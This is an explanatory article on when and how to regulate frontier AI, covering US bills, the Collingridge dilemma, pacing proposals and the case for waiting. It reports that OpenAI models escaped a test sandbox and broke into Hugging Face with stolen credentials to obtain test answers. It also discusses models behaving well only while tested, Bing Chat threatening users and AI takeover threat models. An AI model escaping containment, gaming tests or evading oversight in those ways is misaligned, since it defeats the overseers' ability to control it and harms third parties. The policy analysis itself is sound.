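# Why advanced AI is said to need regulation now, and the argument that younger people will live with its consequences

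## The timing problem and the kinds of rule in dispute

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law, much of it still in draft, that governs how companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence models. Much of the dispute is over whether governments should impose binding rules on developers now, wait until the harms are clearer, or first build the ability to act. Supporters of the generational argument consider regulation urgent because people who are young today will live longest with AI's consequences and have little say over them.

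The United States is home to the leading AI developers, and its lawmakers have proposed specific rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

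Others want stricter or looser rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks, and halt advanced AI development in the meantime. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, has sent lawmakers its own draft, which would require testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and a security programme. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls that draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had resisted calls for greater oversight.

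### Where a rule can take hold

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms are involved. Rules on development, meaning how companies build, test and release models, therefore apply to few companies, while rules on use have to cover everyone who uses the technology.

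A company first pre-trains a model to predict the next fragment of text, using data that covers nearly the whole internet. In post-training, it adjusts the model's behaviour with example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking. The company may use the model internally before releasing it to the public, and may release it in stages. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

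Many laws select models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives California's threshold as 10^26 operations and the EU's, for its heaviest duties, as 10^25. This test is attractive because regulators can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell outside the rules California proposed that year. The o1 models drew much of their ability from post-training and from extra computing time spent on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to companies, chosen by their spending on research or computing.

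Checks at release have a different gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, are likely to do so during training, when they are hardest to detect. A company could then be running a dangerous model on its own systems well before any release check applied. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before internal use as well. Other rules apply even later. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Office of Rep. Lieu announced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which would help if a harm unfolded slowly enough for someone to intervene.

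### From disclosure to prohibition

The proposals run roughly from weak to strong, and "regulate now" means something different at each step.

Transparency laws make developers publish safety plans and report incidents but do not let the government stop a model. The standard example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The law concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of human control over AI. CSIS found that the major developers already follow many of the practices that such laws require, so the laws can take effect almost at once. The burden is small because each company still decides largely for itself what to look for.

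Mandatory testing goes further. Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. Legislators in California and New York put this requirement in their own bills but later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Requiring such testing now means relying on an immature science. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe great uncertainty about how to measure dangerous properties, or even which ones should cause alarm. Mandatory testing also requires enough competent evaluators, and demand for them is about to rise because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to engage external safety auditors.

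Under pre-release approval, also called licensing, a company may not release a model until a government or authorised body accepts its test results. The MONITOR Act would make this a legal requirement. The events of summer 2026 suggest that a government can start blocking releases within weeks, though writing fair standards for doing so takes longer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to its limited preview. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name, and its main complaint is that the government never published the standards.

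Liability is hard to place on the scale because it doesn't require companies to get permission, yet it could cost them more than any licence. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general sue for damages if they failed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were also seeking a duty of care. Such a law could influence companies from the day it took effect, because the courts already exist. But companies would pay damages only after the harm had happened, and the worst harms would exceed what any company could pay.

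Pacing means deliberately delaying the development of AI above a given capability. The SAFE AI Act would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. More often, people who call for pacing "now" want something short of a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They argued that those tools do not yet exist and that no company or country will slow down alone. In an appeal that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Congress.

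The strictest kind of rule in dispute is a ban. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets out prison terms of up to 20 years and what it calls a "corporate death penalty". Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the ban would apply much earlier in AI development than its title suggests.

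The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause advanced development until a new agency has rules in place, which is its sharpest difference from the SAFE AI Act. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE AI Act co-sponsor Don Beyer urged Congress to act "swiftly", but that proposal would let companies carry on for about 18 months while officials prepared most of the rules, with only an emergency power to halt a model in the meantime.

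### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, then at Aston University, described this timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology can be controlled early in its life, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, illustrates the dilemma with the motor car. In 1906, before cars were in wide use, a Royal Commission studied the dangers they might bring to Britain's roads. The main danger was thought to be the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and attempts to cut them face economic and political obstacles.

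People who prefer to wait can point out that the commissioners examined the question early and focused on dust, so a law built on their findings would have done nothing for the climate, while those who prefer to act can point to the century that followed. The dilemma identifies two drawbacks but gives no way to compare them. Choosing when to legislate also requires claims about AI in particular: how quickly people would lose the ability to control it, how much they would learn from another year of watching, whether the first serious harm would be small enough to learn from, and whether a legislature could easily undo a bad rule. Early limits can also do damage. Chesterman writes that after the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, its researchers fell behind their counterparts abroad.

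Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". It does not settle the matter either, because it is a reason to delay a law, which could be written better later, and also a reason to delay a model, which could still be left unbuilt.

Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting harms and more about keeping decisions flexible or reversible. Chesterman thinks this is hard as well, since it can mean acting only after the harm is done. Some rules can also ease the dilemma by producing the missing knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that reducing uncertainty is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. A reporting duty does that, so ignorance of the harms is a weak objection to it. It is a much stronger objection to a prohibition, which stops people from learning how the forbidden systems behave. Supporters of a ban would answer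 that some experiments are too dangerous to run.

### How the call for early rules grew

In 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late", according to a Guardian report reproduced in Joe.My.God.'s *Elon Musk Warns*. Musk argued that regulation normally follows a run of bad events, a public outcry and years of delay, and that this had been tolerable only because earlier technologies did not threaten civilisation. His argument adds a claim about irreversible harm to the later half of Collingridge's dilemma. At the time, ChatGPT was still more than five years away, and there was little for a statute to regulate.

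In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Only the March letter called for a particular action by a particular time, though people often cite the two together. OpenAI also openly advocated licensing that year, according to CSIS, and governments met in Britain for the first AI safety summit.

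Official enthusiasm faded over the next two years, then partly revived in 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Throughout this period, the language of urgency has been imprecise. More than 200 economists, researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed a July 2026 statement titled "We Must Act Now", which called for immediate preparation, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

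### Three groups behind the word "young"

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gave social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. The comparison only partly fits the generational argument, because it mostly concerns children and the argument also covers young adults and people not yet born.

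Children cannot vote, and they encounter AI mostly as a product. Legislators have tended to respond with rules on how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* records a House subcommittee advancing more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots, with measures such as disclosure and age verification. Congress could pass all of these bills without changing how developers train frontier models, or license frontier models to prevent catastrophes without changing the chatbots children use. Evidence that chatbots harm children is therefore, on its own, a poor argument for binding rules on frontier developers.

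Young adults can vote and organise, and a youth movement on AI already exists, so they have some say, though a limited one. They have a stake because their careers are just starting and they expect to live for decades. One measure of what they stand to lose in those decades is life-years lost, the years people would otherwise have lived, added up over everyone who dies. Someone who dies at 20 loses roughly sixty years, and someone who dies at 75 loses about a dozen.

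People not yet born have no say in today's decisions, which may affect whether they ever exist. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, human extinction does no wrong to those who would never be born. On views that also count these possible people, extinction may be the greatest possible loss. Prioritarianism, which gives a benefit more weight when it goes to someone worse off, ranks the groups differently. A person who dies at 20 has had less life than one who dies at 80, while people born into a richer future may be better off than either.

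FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. A gradual disappearance of entry-level jobs would not qualify, no matter how badly it harmed people in their twenties. The definitions cover sudden disasters, which could kill people of any age.

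## The case for binding rules before the worst harms are proven

People who want binding rules now mostly accept that nobody has proved the worst harms. They argue that proof could come too late to be of any use, and they rely on five premises:

1. AI advances faster than legislatures act.
2. Dangerous abilities may appear suddenly.
3. Some of the harms are irreversible.
4. Competing companies cannot slow down alone.
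5. Regulators take years to build.

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Danger of Runaway AI* (2023) that a regulator should license frontier developers before anyone has seen people lose control of AI. In his scenario, developers build systems that surpass people at persuasion, strategy, hacking and research, design them to pursue goals on their own, and accidentally give them the wrong goals. In his view, rules on products would miss this danger because it comes from the technology itself and not from any one use of it. He added that the danger could emerge very suddenly, especially if AI had already sped up AI research, so rules written in response might take effect too late.

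Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues circulated a similar argument in the same month, October 2023, and published it in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable future models, and proposed requirements that would tighten automatically as AI reached set milestones and relax if progress slowed. This partly addresses the worry about legislating on a bad forecast, since such a law imposes little burden if AI never reaches the milestones, though someone still has to choose and measure them.

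### How fast AI is advancing

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

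METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

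METR also tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. It is also unclear how far the estimate applies to messier work, where answers are harder to mark right or wrong.

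The premise about legislatures holds even at the low end of METR's range. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in June 2026 that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the leading developers. Congress can take several years to pass a single law. If it took two years and AI kept up the doubled pace, the law would arrive after as much progress as used to take four years.

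But the speed of AI development is also a reason to doubt detailed early laws, which would go out of date faster. It favours a short statute that lets an agency revise the tests, rather than one that lists them. The argument from speed also applies to legislatures, not to governments in general, since the Commerce Department needed only weeks to force two models off the market in June 2026.

### Surprise and irreversible harm

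Advances in AI seem sudden partly because companies keep some models secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading no longer holds when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because progress then appears to have sped up more generally. Requiring companies to report on internal models would have given outsiders earlier notice, without giving anyone the power to block a release.

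Developers can be surprised too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment by finding an unknown software vulnerability. The models then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

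This episode supports both sides. A leading developer did not know what its own models were doing, which is what people who fear sudden dangers would predict. Yet the harm was small and people noticed it, so it gave governments a warning they could act on. We can only forecast whether the next warning would do as little harm. Amodei has suggested that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents, behaving as badly, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

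The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that tests before release may miss abilities that appear without notice. Further training or added tools can bring out dangerous abilities in a model that had seemed safe, and removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The think tank concludes that states should decide which systems are too risky to build. Its argument weakens the case for pre-release approval, because approval would rest on tests that may miss dangerous abilities. People who put enough weight on abilities appearing suddenly end up supporting limits on development instead of Davidson's licence.

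Some of the harm AI could do is irreversible, in a modest form or an extreme one. In the modest form, thieves or careless staff leak copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. The unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model showed that this can happen, which is enough to justify security requirements. In the extreme form, people die out or permanently lose control over AI, and there is no precedent to learn from.

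*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures, concludes that governments have to assess extreme risks in advance, because no one can learn from a failure of that kind afterwards. It proposes giving outside assessors the same access as employees and letting the government cap the risk each company may run, for example at roughly 1% a month. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together face about a 42% chance of disaster. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. AI Futures calls its own threshold enormously high but thinks companies might still struggle to meet it, because AI would be changing so rapidly by then. In the same example, it puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development went ahead at full speed.

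Those percentages are guesses. A mistake that can't be undone does more harm, but it is no more likely to happen, and people can imagine almost any technology ending in disaster. The argument therefore also needs a believable account of how the disaster would happen. The Hugging Face break-in made it much easier to believe one part of that account, that AI systems could attack targets nobody had chosen for them. It did not show whether such systems could permanently escape human control.

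### Why companies might not slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each keeps going because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Competition has weakened safety elsewhere. According to the Centre for Future Generations, before a fatal 2018 crash, Uber's engineers had disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look worse than its competitors.

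*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI industry employees, made this argument on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to back an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development on purpose. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

The number of signatories rose from 1,171 in an early copy to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough calculation that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed on the first day. The letter is therefore better evidence about senior researchers than about the workforce, though many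 people who agree with a letter never sign it. Some critics thought it too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, objected to its opening promise of a better future and compared its authors to engineers who praise a bridge that might collapse.

Companies have taken some burdensome steps alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Neither step shows that a company could stay slow for a year while its competitors caught up, as the premise describes. A joint slowdown also faces legal obstacles, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

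The same dilemma exists between countries, and an American statute binds only companies that do business in America. AI Futures argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. A slowdown would have this effect only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying American work.

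### How long it takes to build a regulator

Some rules need regulators that take years to build, but others don't. AI Futures thinks the US government could make companies pace development today with almost no preparation. The simplest method would be a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.

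AI Futures's other options are more precise but take more work. The government could reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from ordinary research, so companies would have to publish anything they counted as safety research. They would then gain little from mislabeling ordinary research, because their rivals could use the results too. Another option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The cap on monthly risk would take the longest to prepare. It needs competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies, and AI Futures admits that a hostile government could abuse it more easily than the other options.

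A government that hasn't prepared can still act in an emergency, but only crudely. That is a good reason to set up an agency early and give it legal powers, though it doesn't show that the agency should use them straight away.

### Which rules need which premises

The premises about slow legislatures and slow regulators concern when to make rules and don't favour one kind of rule over another. That choice depends more on the other three premises.

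| Form of rule | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | Companies know things about the risks that outsiders don't | Companies largely choose what to look for |
| Mandatory outside testing | Dangerous abilities can appear unannounced, and tests can find them | Models may behave differently when tested |
| Pre-release approval | As for testing, and harm after release would be irreversible or too large to repair | The harm may start inside the company |
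| Liability | A court can put a value on the harm, and the company can pay | It fails for the worst harms |
| Pacing | Abilities are outrunning safeguards, and competition prevents voluntary restraint | Rivals abroad may not slow down |
| Ban | Irreversible harm is likely, and no safeguard in prospect would prevent it | It needs the most confident forecast |

The case for a transparency law depends on hardly any of the five premises. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control can still want to know what the companies have found. The case for a ban depends on irreversible harm being likely, not merely possible. If the evidence for that is weak, the premises about suddenness and competition can't make up for it.

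### When a demand for proof prevents the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer people who want governments to wait for evidence. Governor Newsom, for example, had called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, and seventeen researchers had argued that highly committal policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and his co-authors also value evidence, but they argue that too high a standard blocks the rules that would produce the evidence.

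The companies hold most of the relevant evidence. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Some evidence may therefore never exist unless the law requires companies to produce it. Companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Five of the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard had industry ties that their article did not disclose. Even honest records can mislead people before a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

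The remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. If developers had to document their systems' risks, and courts could compare one company's records with another's, careful work would give a company a legal advantage.

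Their argument supports transparency laws and outside risk assessments. It does little to support Davidson's proposed licence, because they think uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules of that kind.

Casper and colleagues also draw on history. They print three passages with the subjects blacked out and invite readers to guess which is which. In one, from 1965, a cancer doctor tells Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, Fred Singer writes that climate science is too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The third comes from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues end by quoting S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company to deny and delay, and who later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and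 delay".

The resemblance proves less than it seems to, because someone with a good reason to wait would say much the same thing. The evidence also differed. By 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing the US Surgeon General's conclusion that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas nobody had a comparable finding about loss of control over AI when the paper appeared. The paper's examples were also chosen from disputes in which the warnings turned out to be right. Its argument about incentives is stronger and doesn't depend on the comparison.

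To show how much governments could still do, they listed fifteen measures that would produce evidence. These include registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They then scored seven governments as of February 2025:

| Government | In place | Partial or only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
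| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom had only one measure in place, a government institute that studies AI. No government fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' records. The scores measure written rules, not enforcement. Brazil's scores are too high because the paper treats a bill as law when only the Senate had passed it. The American row leaves out state laws, which have since narrowed some of its gaps. California now requires incident reports, and Illinois requires outside evaluators.

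Casper and colleagues answer two objections from industry. The first is that the work would be a burden, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that paperwork will lead to stricter rules. They reply that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information.

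### How Amodei moved from disclosure to binding tests

Amodei applied this reasoning as the evidence came in, and his position changed with it. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 and wrote two public letters about it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that the dangers were foreseeable at the time but their exact form was not. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that, with a fixed list of requirements, items that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turned out not to be on the list. Such problems are much harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own policy.

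Anthropic therefore put disclosure first. In late 2024 it urged governments to adopt narrowly targeted rules within eighteen months, and in 2025 it supported the transparency laws in California and New York.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that "the risks are clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. The main evidence was what Mythos could do to computer security. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or deter a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei compared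 the system to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

The evidence was much stronger for cybersecurity, where Mythos had demonstrated the danger, than for other risks. Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind, so even this proposal asked for binding rules on some harms before anyone had proved them. An outside review soon gave a reason not to rely on a company's own judgement about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

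In June, Amodei warned against getting ahead of the dangers. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because of the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. Amodei still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, but still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another passage, in which Amodei says that complying with such a law should not shield companies from liability.

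These changes support the premise about speed, but they also make a statute harder to draft, because a law that matched Amodei's views in June would have been too weak for him by September.

They also come from an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A leading company may lose little from a rule that slows everyone. The rule may still be a good one, but this conflict of interest is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write it.

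On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. The organisations included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. They believed voluntary transparency would go only as far as the companies allowed.

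The coalition argued that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts should have made it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents show that developers had lost control of models during tests, which is a good argument for outside audits. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of human extinction, and the letter did not explain how one could lead to the other. Its signatories went further than the employees had in July by asking for enforceable standards, not just the tools for a later slowdown. They left the government to decide what those standards should require.

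## The case for waiting until the risks are clearer

People can favor waiting and still think AI may be dangerous. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* and later co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, said in 2024 that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. He still opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed that year, as premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he argued that legislators who waited for evidence could write a better-aimed law. He also argued that strong evidence would push the federal government to act, and he considered it better suited to the job than California. He worried that a state that regulated one new technology on almost entirely speculative grounds might do the same to others.

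Most supporters of SB 1047 agreed with Ball that the models of the time weren't dangerous, and the bill would not have covered any model then available to the public. They disagreed with him about whether there would still be time to act once dangerous models appeared.

### Ball's three conditions

Ball argued that waiting would be a disaster only if three things all happened:

1. Models leap from causing little harm to being able to cause catastrophic harm, such as $500 million in damage.
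2. Nobody adequately controls those models.
3. Policymakers stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model only just good enough to help with one could enable very large losses. A model that could help people make bioweapons at all could presumably help them make potent ones, although they would still need equipment and laboratory work.

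Ball saw four ways people might fail to control such a model. A developer could publish its weights from the start, but frontier models cost billions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone with the money would be so reckless. A company could guard a closed model badly, but he expected companies to monitor their users and notice attempts to get around the safeguards. An open developer such as Meta or Mistral could copy abilities already shown to be dangerous in closed models, but investors and the public were watching these companies. Lastly, a hostile group or state could build its own model. Ball thought a state might manage it, but pointed out that a lawsuit from California's attorney general would do little to deter one.

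He didn't believe that governments would stay indifferent. During the pandemic, the US government took radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks. He thought it could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to seize the AI companies' computers and intellectual property. California's legislators had also taken SB 1047 a long way without evidence of catastrophic abilities, so he expected them to do more if they had such evidence.

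### Whether all three conditions have to hold

The chance that three events all happen is no higher than the chance of the least likely one, so Ball needs only one condition to be very improbable. Ball gave no figures, but as an illustration, suppose that the leap has a 50% chance, poor control 30% and indifference 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is 3%.

However, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. A sudden leap would leave companies less time to prepare safeguards and officials less time to notice, making the other two conditions more likely. Ball also judged the four routes to poor control one at a time, although any one of them would be enough. If four independent routes each have a 10% chance, there is a 34% chance that at least one occurs.

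Two of Ball's conditions are also stricter than they need to be. Steady progress in models is enough if it is faster than legislation, and policymakers who care a great deal could still fail by spending 18 months negotiating. Both conditions could be replaced with one that is easier to meet, namely that a convincing warning comes too late for governments to get a working safeguard in place before the catastrophe. Six months might be enough for an emergency order but not for a new agency.

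Ball considered customers who misuse a closed model, but not a model that attacks outsiders during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. He also said little about gradual harm. If AI slowly eliminated entry-level jobs, there would be no leap, and he conceded that American government had struggled with slow-moving problems such as the federal debt.

He could have strengthened his case by adding that waiting is to blame for a disaster only if an early law would have prevented it. SB 1047 could not have restrained a hostile state, so its supporters can't count a disaster caused by one against waiting.

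Whether a small risk justifies a law depends on the size of the possible harm. A 3% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $15 million, and a burdensome law could easily cost more. A 3% chance of human extinction would justify enormous expense. Ball's argument is therefore stronger for harms near the bill's threshold than for the extreme harms that many advocates of early rules fear most.

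The events of 2026 support his claim that governments would not stay indifferent. In May, Ball discussed on the podcast Scaling Laws (2026) why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to require that models be vetted before release. In June the administration used export controls instead, giving about 90 minutes' notice, as Ball complained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026). Governments that wait can still act fast, but they may have to stretch laws written for other purposes.

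### Rules that outlast their reasons

Ball's case for patience later changed. In 2024 he had accepted that AI progress might stall, as it had before. In an interview recorded in September 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or even 90%. He now argued that nobody yet understood the shape or the economics of the technology, and that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. He feared that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement and so bring about the future it was trying to avoid.

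Ball gave open models, whose weights anyone can download, as an example. He worried about AI companies becoming so rich that ordinary people lost their power, and thought open models might prevent this by spreading the technology widely. If so, rules that discouraged them could do lasting damage. But he accepted that open models might turn out to be terrible. He also did not know whether AI companies would become more like utilities, selling much the same product, or more like the monopolist Standard Oil.

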